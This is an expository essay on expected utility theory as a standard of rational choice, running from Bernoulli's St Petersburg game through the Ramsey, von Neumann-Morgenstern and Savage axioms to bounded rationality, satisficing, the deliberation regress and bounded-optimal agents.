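# Whether expected utility maximisation is the right standard for rational choice

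## 1713 to 1954: the rule and the axioms it came to rest on

Expected utility theory is the standard account in philosophy, economics and statistics of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Its rule is to pick the act with the highest average utility, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Mathematicians arrived at an early form of the rule in the seventeenth century while working out fair prices for games of chance. The usual defence was that a gambler who plays long enough receives the average. Between 1926 and 1954, Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage gave the rule a different basis. They stated conditions on an agent's preferences and found that any agent who meets them ranks its options exactly as some maximiser of expected utility would. Philosophers still disagree about whether that result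 gives anyone a reason to follow the rule.

### One decision in numbers

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, its states and its outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world may be that affects how the act turns out but is outside the agent's control. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and its description has to include everything about it that the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone setting out on a long walk. Her possible acts are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, and the states are rain and no rain. The possible outcomes are that she ends up wet, dry but burdened with an umbrella, or dry and unburdened.

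The calculation uses credences and utilities. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the walker's credence in rain is 0.6. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, burdened: 5 | dry, burdened: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
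| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, unburdened: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

By the rule she should take the umbrella. (The calculation assumes that carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather.)

If the same three outcomes instead have utilities of 2, 4 and 8, getting wet is still the worst and staying dry and unburdened still the best, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The ranking of acts therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as on their order. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking of acts unchanged.

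It is hard to say what makes a particular utility number correct. The modern answer starts from preference. To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or choiceworthy. Some economists identify preference with what the agent would choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), regard it as a judgement that explains the choice.

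### Consistency condition, criterion, procedure

The demand to maximise expected utility can mean any of three things, and an argument against one may not count against the others.

Read as a consistency condition, the rule concerns how an agent's preferences fit together. An agent meets it if some set of utilities and credences gives the preferred act the higher expected utility in every case. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, compares this with consistency in belief, where a logician can find a set of beliefs inconsistent without knowing which of them are true. To object to the rule, one has to describe preferences that no utilities and credences fit but that a clear-headed person can still defend. Showing that someone wants foolish things is not enough. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, and decision theorists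 who read the rule this way mostly follow him.

A criterion of rational choice specifies which choice is rational, given the agent's actual credences and utilities. To challenge expected utility maximisation as a criterion, a critic needs a case where those credences and utilities are clear but the act with the highest expected utility is still the wrong choice, or a case where the expected utility has no definite value.

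A procedure is a method for reaching a choice: list the acts and states, assign the numbers, multiply, add, and compare. One can reasonably object that a procedure is slow, takes more effort than it is worth, or is beyond the agent's powers, but these objections don't apply to the criterion. A walker who takes her umbrella out of habit does what the criterion requires without calculating anything. Buchak similarly distinguishes using the theory to guide one's own choices from using it to assess someone else's.

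All three demands concern how an agent ought to choose. The claim that people actually maximise expected utility is a separate, empirical one, and observation counts against it. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, mention shoppers who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the drive saves $10 either way. They also cite experiments in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found reliable departures from the rule. One can accept all these findings and still hold that the shoppers are making a mistake. The empirical claim does matter to those who use the theory to infer people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour, since the method works only if people come at least close to maximising.

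### The St Petersburg game and the curve of utility

In 1654 Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre Fermat about how two gamblers should divide the stakes when they have to break off a game. He proposed giving each player the expected value of his position in money, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. This became a general rule for valuing any gamble.

In September 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli sent his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort a problem that challenged the rule that a gamble is worth its expected payoff. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling each time. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so every possible ending contributes half a ducat to the expected payoff. Because there are infinitely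 many possible endings, the expected payoff is infinite, and by the rule Paul should refuse any finite price for his place in the game. But Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell it for twenty ducats.

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a 1738 paper submitted to the academy in St Petersburg, the city that gave the game its name. The paper begins with a poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing. Its expected value is ten thousand ducats, but the poor man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Since the ticket is the same for both, the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each of them. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already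 has. In symbols, du = b·dx/x, where x is wealth and b is a constant, so utility is logarithmic in wealth: u(x) = b log x, up to an additive constant.

Paul's game then has a finite value. If his wealth is a, the game is worth the sum D for which

log(a + D) = ½ log(a + 1) + ¼ log(a + 2) + ⅛ log(a + 4) + …

For a man who owns nothing, the right-hand side is log 2 multiplied by (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …). The series adds up to 1, so D is exactly two ducats. Bernoulli gives D as about three ducats for a man with ten, about four for a man with a hundred, and about six for a man with a thousand.

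He also applied the theory to insurance. In his example, a merchant has goods at sea that will sell for ten thousand rubles if they arrive, but five in a hundred ships on that route sink. Insurance costs eight hundred rubles. The expected loss is only five hundred, so a merchant who maximised expected money would never buy it. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should sell it to him if the insurer's wealth is above about 14,243 rubles. Both sides then gain expected utility, which explains why people trade insurance.

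The logarithm is not the only curve that gives the game a finite value. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had worked out a similar solution in 1728, in which satisfaction grows with the square root of money, and he valued the game at just under three ducats. Bernoulli thought his own curve highly probable but could not prove it, and he admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly two thousand ducats more to buy his freedom. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, prizes that grow fast enough also make the expectation infinite again. Nicolas accepted his cousin's method for a man weighing his own prospects, but doubted that it suited a judge who has to value the prospects fairly between the players. He had noticed that Daniel Bernoulli's rule concerned what one person has reason to choose, whereas Pascal's concerned what a gamble is worth between any two parties.

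### Why the average?

Bernoulli changed what goes into the average but gave no argument for averaging itself, which he took over from his predecessors. The traditional argument for averaging appeals to repetition. If someone takes the same gamble many times and the rounds are independent, then by the law of large numbers the average result per round will very probably be close to the expected value. So whoever picks the gamble with the higher expectation will very probably do better in the end.

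But a person who faces a choice once does not receive an average. The walker either gets wet or stays dry, and a patient deciding about an operation will not make that decision a thousand times. Good and bad luck may roughly cancel over a lifetime of different gambles, which helps justify using averages when the stakes are small. It does little to justify using them for the few large decisions on which the rest depend, and a gambler ruined in an early round cannot play the later ones. Bernoulli wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain.

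Repetition does not settle the matter even when it is possible. *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* discusses an even-chance bet in which a win pays about twice what a loss costs. The chance of avoiding a loss is one half on a single toss and above 99 per cent across a hundred tosses, but the largest possible loss is also a hundred times greater. The whole series is itself a single gamble, very likely to pay but with a tiny chance of disaster. Deciding whether to accept it therefore requires a way to judge single gambles, which the long-run argument was supposed to provide. Buchak reports that such defences have fallen out of favour and that arguments for axioms have replaced them.

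### Ramsey: from bets to credences

Most decisions, unlike bets on dice and coins, do not come with known probabilities. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. Many of his contemporaries thought degrees of belief unfit for serious theory unless behaviour could reveal them. Ramsey reasoned that people act on their beliefs, so their bets should show how strong those beliefs are. But a bet depends on desire as well as belief. Someone who turns down a ten-pound bet on rain at even odds may doubt that it will rain, or may not care much about winning ten pounds.

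*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* sets out the steps by which Ramsey separated credence from utility. He began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth does not in itself matter to the agent, such as that a certain coin will land heads. If the agent wants a prize and is indifferent between getting it on heads and getting it on tails, her credence in heads is one half, however much she values the prize.

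That coin becomes a measuring instrument for utility. If the agent is indifferent between having X outright and tossing the coin for Y or Z, then X lies exactly halfway between Y and Z in utility. By halving again and again one obtains as fine a scale as one likes. With utilities in hand, the credence in any other proposition q follows from a bet on it. Find an X that the agent values exactly as much as the bet "Y if q, Z if not". Then

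credence in q = (u(X) − u(Z)) / (u(Y) − u(Z)).

If Y has utility 10, Z has utility 0, and the agent would exchange the bet for something of utility 6, her credence in q is 0.6.

The last step works only if the agent values the bet at its expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that it also presupposes that her credences in q and in not-q add up to 1. So Ramsey's method measures the credences of someone who already maximises expected utility, and cannot establish that she does. He seems to have become less inclined to take the measurement as psychology. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. He died the following year, leaving his axioms without a full proof.

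### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms

The result that made the theory standard in economics came from a book on games. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, set out from the old attempt to describe exactly how an individual pursues the greatest utility. They considered lotteries, meaning prospects that yield various prizes with known probabilities, where a prize may itself be a ticket in a further lottery. Their axioms constrain an agent's preferences among lotteries, and say nothing of utility. In a common modern statement they run:

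1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If B is at least as good as A in the agent's eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
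4. Independence. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, for every C and every p.

Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. Independence and completeness have drawn most of the criticism. The best-known defence of transitivity is that a trader can take money from an agent with circular preferences by leading them through a series of trades back to where they started. An objection to continuity is that few people say they would accept any chance of death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

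The axioms let us derive a person's utilities from her preferences. Suppose she likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and the utility of Amsterdam at 0. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as going to Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. We can find the utility of every other prize in the same way.

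Now suppose she is offered a lottery with a one-half chance of Bangkok and a one-quarter chance each of Cardiff and Amsterdam. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good without changing the value of the whole. This leaves a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam in which the probability of Cardiff is ½ × ¾ + ¼ = 5/8, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a lottery between the best prize and the worst, in which the probability of the best prize equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers a higher probability of the best prize, anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function obeys all four axioms, as the computer formalisation in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*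 (2018) confirms.

Bernoulli began with a quantity of satisfaction and derived from it what a person should prefer, whereas here the preferences come first and the utility function summarises them. The function is fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen, and it cannot be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Two holidaymakers may give the same answers even though one longs to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

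Economists soon treated the axioms as a theory of what "the rational man" does. *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), which derives the rule from four postulates, presents them this way in its abstract. The postulates allow gambling but not the "love of danger". A taste for long shots fits a utility function that rises steeply with the size of the prize, but no utility function fits a person who values two prizes equally and would rather toss a coin between them than have either for certain. The axioms therefore rule out some attitudes to risk that do not seem obviously irrational.

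### Savage, and acts that nobody could perform

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, combined the two lines of work in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory an act assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent has preferences among acts. He derived both a utility function and a credence function from these preferences alone, without the known probabilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed and without a special coin.

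Savage's first axiom is that preferences among acts are complete and transitive. His second, the sure-thing principle, serves as his independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome when it rains, the preference between them depends only on what they yield when it doesn't. Another axiom requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, and another requires that the event an agent prefers to bet on not depend on the prize. The agent must also prefer some things to others. Further, more technical axioms require, among other things, that the space of possibilities be infinitely divisible. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all these axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

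Savage derived credences from preferences between bets. By his definition, someone thinks rain more likely than snow if she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize. Comparing any two events this way requires a bet on each, with any pair of outcomes as win and loss. To rank the outcomes themselves, there must also be, for each outcome, an act that yields it in every state. The theorem therefore requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

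Most Savage acts are not things anybody could do. Suppose a walker can have a very comfortable stroll (no umbrella, no rain), a comfortable one (umbrella, whatever the weather) or a miserable wet one. With two states and three outcomes there are nine Savage acts, and going out with an umbrella and going out without one are two of them. One of the other seven gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. No choice could reveal how she ranks that act. Her preference has to be a judgement about an imaginary option, and completeness requires her to have one for every option of this kind.

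### What a representation theorem proves

Results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's are called representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, then there are credences and utilities such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. This holds however she formed her preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that this is far too little to support a norm. A cash machine can be represented as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it a clerk. They reject the argument that we ought to maximise expected utility because our preferences ought to obey the axioms and anyone who obeys them can be represented as maximising expected utility. These premises show at most that we ought to be representable as maximisers. They imagine a man called Jones who wants nothing more than to drink the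 old whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits the preferences of some possible maximiser with puritan tastes, so if representability were the only standard, he would have done nothing irrational.

The gap matters even for people who act on their preferences. Suppose the holidaymaker's desire for Bangkok is exactly midway in strength between her desires for Amsterdam and Cardiff, but she is cautious and gives up Bangkok only for a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The theorem then assigns Bangkok a utility of 3/4. She obeys every axiom but does not maximise the expected satisfaction of her desires, because Bangkok is at 1/2 on the scale of how strongly she desires each city. A similar problem affects credences, because Savage's construction assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the umbrella-carrier whose credence in rain is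 0.6 has the same preferences as someone whose credence is 0.3 and whose utilities are twice as large in rain and 4/7 as large in fine weather.

Closing the gap requires a further premise, that the credences and utilities in the representation are the ones the agent really has. Meacham and Weisberg argue that defenders of this premise face a dilemma. If it is a claim about psychology, there is no evidence for it, because experiments show that people reliably break the axioms and nobody has studied the psychology of an agent who satisfies them all. If it is true by definition, because "credence" and "utility" just mean whatever the theorem assigns, then every agent who has credences and utilities automatically maximises expected utility. The norm then forbids nothing, and it does not apply to ordinary people, who break the axioms.

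Several replies try to do without the psychological premise. One is to settle for the conclusion that we ought to act *as if* we maximised. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this says hardly more than that our preferences ought to obey the axioms, which the argument already assumed, so the theorem adds almost nothing. David Christensen, a philosopher who defends probabilistic credences, replaced the psychological premise with the normative one that a person ought to prefer to stake a prize on whichever proposition she believes more strongly. Given the axioms, he argued, only probabilities will satisfy this. But only the order of the credences matters to such bets. Replacing every probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns an even chance into 0 and an impossibility into −1, and leaves every preference between bets unchanged, though the new numbers break all the laws of probability. Lyle Zynda accepted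 this consequence and held that the two sets of numbers describe the same state of mind. That view has a serious drawback, because one can then no longer say that somebody thinks rain *much* more likely than snow.

The reply that Buchak describes as the most popular today concedes more to the critics. It holds that preferences define utility and that the norm is wide in scope, requiring only that a person have preferences that *some* utility function fits. She contrasts this with the narrow norm, which requires a person to maximise the expectation of the utility function they already have. On the wide reading, the holidaymaker has no second scale that the theorem could get wrong. If Jones prefers pouring the whisky away, then pouring it away has the higher utility for him. If he prefers drinking it, his fault is that he acts against his preference, which no axiom about preferences was meant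 to prevent. This position is coherent, and it escapes the dilemma by treating the rule as a consistency condition. But it gives up the criterion in its original sense, in which utilities exist before preferences and determine what a person should prefer. The arithmetic is still of some use to someone with firm preferences about simple lotteries, who can derive her utilities from them and then work out what consistency requires of her in a complicated case.

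The case for the rule therefore depends on the axioms, and its defenders disagree about how to support them. Buchak suggests reading them as conditions on preferring the means to one's ends. That works well for the requirement to prefer an act that is better in some state and worse in none, which every maximiser meets. It works less well elsewhere, and she grants that not every axiom has such a direct argument. Patrick Maher thinks that there is no conclusive argument for the axioms and that the theory has to be justified by its results. Meacham and Weisberg, who are critics, want philosophers to defend the rule as they defend principles in ethics, by testing it against considered judgements about what people should do in particular cases. Their view is close to Maher's on this point, and both give the theorem only a small role in the defence.

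## 1952 to 1995: agents who cannot do the calculation

Savage's axioms require an agent to rank every possible act, and with only ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion of them. In 1952, two years before Savage's book, the British statistician I. J. Good observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so a real agent has reason to limit both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* counts Good and the American social scientist Herbert Simon among the first to draw attention to these demands. In their early writings, both kept expected utility as the standard of rational choice, but they disagreed with its other defenders about what it requires of someone who cannot do the calculation.

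### Simon and the option that is good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) listed what economic theory required of a chooser. She must know every outcome each option could lead to, put a value on every outcome, and be able to rank any two of them. To maximise expected utility, she must also attach a probability to each outcome. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform these computations, or could perform them, in choices that are at all complex.

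Simon proposed a simpler procedure, now known as satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least she will accept, then looks at her options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon tried this kind of method on two chess positions. Eight further moves by each side can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play.

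Satisficing can be read as a rival to expected utility, since a satisficer stops without knowing whether something better is available, or as a low-effort way of maximising. Simon's main example, a man selling his house, supports the second reading. Offers come in day by day, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In an appendix, Simon worked out which acceptance price gives the highest expected sale price. On any day, it equals the amount the seller can expect to get if he refuses that day and sets the best acceptance prices for later days.

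Suppose the seller has three days, cares only about the expected price, and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $9,000, $16,000 or $20,000.

- On the third day he must take what comes, which is worth $15,000 on average.
- On the second day he should therefore accept anything above $15,000. His expected price at the start of that day is a third of $15,000 + $16,000 + $20,000, or $17,000.
- On the first day he should hold out for more than $17,000, so he refuses $16,000, though he would take it a day later. His expected price at the outset is $18,000.

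In this example, the seller who maximises expected utility is a satisficer with a falling aspiration level. A seller who keeps the level at $15,000 for the first two days can expect about $17,667, only $333 less than the maximiser. A seller who takes the first offer can expect $15,000, so a rough aspiration level captures most of the gain from maximising.

But the seller had to know the probabilities of all later offers to find the best levels. Simon pointed out that this is nearly complete information about the market, and that a real seller will start high, watch the offers and adjust. He also noted that if an agent could measure the pay-off and the cost of finding further options on one scale, there would be an optimal degree of persistence, and one could say whether a more persistent agent was more or less rational. But his main argument was that agents generally do not know these costs.

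One objection to satisficing is that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory prices, yet a rational person would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a good enough approximation when extra money adds little utility. Neither reply defends someone who has both offers and takes the lower one for no reason. To that extent satisficing is a procedure for choosing, and Simon wrote that judging whether one procedure is more rational than another usually requires a broader criterion that covers both.

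Some agents have no complete ranking to maximise. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no way to trade these off. On Simon's account, she can set a separate aspiration level for each and accept a job that meets all three. Maximising requires a single scale, which she lacks, so in this case satisficing does not approximate a maximum. Simon's objection here is to the assumption that preferences are complete, and it would hold even if computation took no time or effort.

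### A bet on a digit of pi

Simon's chooser lacks facts about buyers and chess positions, but another kind of ignorance is ruled out altogether by Savage's axioms. They require logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows logically from what one knows. Savage raised this difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Suppose somebody has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit is the same in every possible state of the world, so only one of the ten possible bets can win, and it wins in every state. An agent who obeys the axioms prefers that bet and gives full credence to the right digit. As Savage put it, she would have to compute the digit to comply, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

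With a prize of ten dollars, a blind guess at the digit is worth one dollar. Computing the digit raises the bet's value to ten dollars, so anyone for whom the computation costs more than nine dollars does better to guess. Savage thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and "some even laudable". He asked whether the theory itself could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

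The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year that the theory could be made more realistic. A person may know one proposition and know that it implies another, yet not know the second because she has not drawn the inference. Hacking proposed to judge consistency by what is possible as far as the person knows, rather than by what is logically possible. If she has not worked out the digit, all ten values remain possible for her, and she may give each a credence of 0.1. When she finishes the computation, she rules out nine of them and her credences change, though she has observed nothing new.

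This fits how people treat mathematics, but it sets no obvious limit on what is excused. If an agent is at fault only for neglecting implications she has already noticed, an agent who never notices any can believe almost anything without fault. A further requirement is needed about which inferences she ought to draw, and a natural candidate is that she ought to draw those worth the effort.

Others tried to keep the old axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a device that Good put forward in 1983, in which an accomplice knows the digit and tells you only part of what he knows. You can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows, which is an ordinary fact about the world, without being uncertain about a necessary truth. This keeps the mathematics intact but changes what the uncertainty is about. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept logical omniscience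 as the ideal and measured how far a set of credences falls short of it. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) instead works towards a system of axioms for agents who are not logically omniscient.

### Small worlds

Savage had already faced a related problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Taken literally, his theory describes a person who makes a single decision in life, surveying every way the world might be and choosing one plan that covers them all. Savage compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", and thought it ridiculous to suppose that anyone could do it. Even planning a picnic or playing chess this way is beyond human powers.

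His remedy was to apply the theory to a small world, a simplified description of the situation with few states and few outcomes. The umbrella decision used one with two states, rain and no rain. Each outcome in a small world is itself a gamble, because "dry but burdened" leaves open everything that happens to the walker afterwards. The simplification does no harm if the utility of each outcome equals the expected utility of the gamble it stands for, and if the credences match those the agent would have in the full description.

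Maximising expected utility in a small world can lead to a bad choice if the small world leaves out something that matters. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. Suppose the walker then remembers that on half of all rainy days the wind wrecks her umbrella and she gets wet, with utility 0. Taking it is now worth 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5, so she should leave it at home. Both calculations apply the rule correctly. She can't use the rule to choose between the two small worlds without working through the larger world, which she adopted a small world to avoid. Savage admitted that he had no practical test for whether a small world was satisfactory.

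### What a thought is worth

I. J. Good treated the decision whether to deliberate further as a choice in its own right. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary, or "Type I", rationality from "Type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility with the time and effort of deliberation taken into account. A Type II agent thinks further only if the expected benefit outweighs that time and effort.

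The benefit is the value of computation, meaning the expected gain from thinking further before acting, before the cost of thinking is subtracted. Suppose an agent currently values act A at 10 and act B at 9. Further thought has a 0.2 chance of showing that B is worth 14, and a 0.8 chance of showing that it is worth 7.75. (The average of these is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 7.75 = 9, as it should be if 9 was a fair estimate.)

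| What thinking shows | Chance | Value of A | Value of B | Choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than it looked | 0.2 | 10 | 14 | B, worth 14 |
| B is worse than it looked | 0.8 | 10 | 7.75 | A, worth 10 |

If the agent acts at once, it picks A and gets 10. If it thinks first, it can expect 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8. Thinking first adds 0.8, so it is worthwhile only if the thinking itself takes away less than 0.8.

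The gain comes entirely from the chance that thinking will change the choice. If good news raised B only to 9.8 and bad news lowered it to 8.8, the agent would pick A either way, and the thinking would be worth nothing. This is why it can be rational to settle small matters quickly and to stop deliberating about large ones once there is a clear favourite.

The calculation also depends on Hacking's kind of uncertainty. If B's value is uncertain only because it depends on the result of a computation, as with the digit of pi, a logically omniscient agent already knows whether B is worth 14 or 7.75. The value of computation is always zero for that agent, so Good's proposal is useful only to agents who violate Savage's axioms.

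### The regress

The agent in the example knew that the chance was 0.2 and the possible values 14 and 7.75. A real agent has to estimate these numbers, which takes thought. Suppose that thinking about B reduces the value the agent ends up with by 0.5, and that working out whether to do so reduces it by a further 0.4. After working this out, the agent finds that thinking about B would add an expected 0.8 and subtract 0.5, so it rightly goes ahead. It ends with an expected 10.8 − 0.9 = 9.9, less than the 10 it could have had by picking A immediately.

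An agent could avoid such losses by first asking whether the estimate was worth making. But answering that question also takes time and effort, so the agent would first have to decide whether it was worth answering, and so on without end.

An agent with an endless series of levels to work through can never start, even if the total effort is finite. Suppose each level takes a tenth as much effort as the one below. Starting from 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.005 + …, which is under 0.56, so the thinking would still be worthwhile. But the agent has to finish each level before beginning the one below, and an endless series has no highest level to begin with.

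In the late 1980s, economists asked whether the theory of optimal choice could deal with this regress. Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, treated it as a problem for that theory in particular. The regress arises from the demand to optimise, so a satisficer can stop at the first good enough procedure without having to show that stopping was optimal. Many people already held that a person can be rational without optimising. Philippe Mongin later went further in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, using the regress to question the converse, that whoever optimises is rational, which even theorists of bounded rationality had accepted.

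Barton Lipman reached a more favourable conclusion in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He began from the complaint that it is inconsistent to model an agent of limited rationality as choosing the best decision procedure, since an agent who could do that would not be limited. The same complaint applies if the agent instead chooses the best way to choose a procedure, and so on at each higher level. Lipman continued this regress past every finite level and showed that, properly interpreted, it generates a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its own perceptions. Because any further thinking is already among those options, the agent has nothing left to deliberate about and must choose the option it perceives as best.

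Lipman's result answers the charge that describing a limited agent as an optimiser is inconsistent. It is less useful to the agent, because the option the agent perceives as best may be a poor one, and no finite agent could work through the infinite hierarchy in the economist's description. Meacham and Weisberg found a similar gap in representation theorems, which can describe someone as a maximiser without showing how she should choose.

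People stop deliberating at some finite point, often sensibly. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop there. One possible answer is that stopping needs no prior calculation to justify it, just as a person can walk well without first deciding where to place each foot. A habit of stopping early may be good even if the person who has it has never examined it. But we still need to explain what makes the habit good, and that means assessing it over the many occasions on which it operates.

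### From acts to programs

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian made this change of subject exact in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They wanted a standard of rationality that a machine could meet, and they had two objections to Type II rationality. First, choosing the best course of deliberation may be computationally harder than solving the original problem. Second, when considering a single decision, it is hard to see what could justify deliberating less than optimally.

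Their definitions separate what an agent does from the program that makes it do so. An agent function f specifies an action for every history of inputs the agent might receive, at each moment of time. Doing nothing because one is still thinking counts as an action. Let p(e) be the probability of an environment e, and U(f, e) the utility of the course of events that f brings about there. The value of the function is its expected utility:

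V(f) = Σ p(e) · U(f, e), summed over the possible environments.

A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest V among all functions whatever. This takes no account of the machine that has to produce the actions. Let M be a machine and L the set of programs it can run. Each program l in L, running on M, produces some agent function, which we can write as Agent(l, M). The feasible functions are the ones that some program in L produces on time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

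l* = the l in L for which V(Agent(l, M)) is highest.

Chess under tournament rules shows the difference between perfect rationality and bounded optimality. A program that searches the game to its end would eventually find the best move in any position, but it does not play the best chess because its clock runs out during the search. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold roughly 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one must have an expected score against grandmasters that no other exceeds. Such a program is boundedly optimal, even though no program on that machine can be perfectly rational.

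Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for much simpler tasks, such as sorting mail, where a machine must read each address and route the letter before the next one arrives. In a numerical example, they gave a machine three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, the best program runs the third procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the third procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second finishes in time half the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. When the deadline happens to fall at 9 seconds, a machine running the second procedure gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.7, but its program is still optimal for the task.

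This stops the regress for a designer, who chooses the program once, before the machine starts. The time she spends choosing does not count against the few seconds the sorter has for each letter. Once the machine is running, no one has to justify each computation, and any deliberation about how to deliberate is part of the program she has already assessed.

The designer's own choice of program remains hard. "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" does not identify the best program for the eight-megabyte chess computer, but it proposes an easier standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. One way to build such a program is to prepare for successive deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the example with three procedures,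 that program on a machine four times as fast is never behind the best program for the uncertain deadline, and its designer does not need to know the deadline's distribution. A designer can also let the machine learn its procedures from experience, with a provable limit on how far the result falls short.

The regress returns for the agent itself. A person deciding whether to accept a buyer's offer did not choose her program and cannot replace it before the buyer leaves. Working out whether it is the best one takes time, and she has to decide whether to spend that time. The definition also gives her no guidance when she suspects that her usual method has gone wrong in the case at hand. Russell and Subramanian compare the move from evaluating acts to evaluating programs with the move in ethics from judging single acts by their consequences to judging general rules by theirs. Critics of rule-based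 ethics have long asked why anyone should follow a good rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and a bounded-optimal agent who doubts her program can ask the same question about following it.

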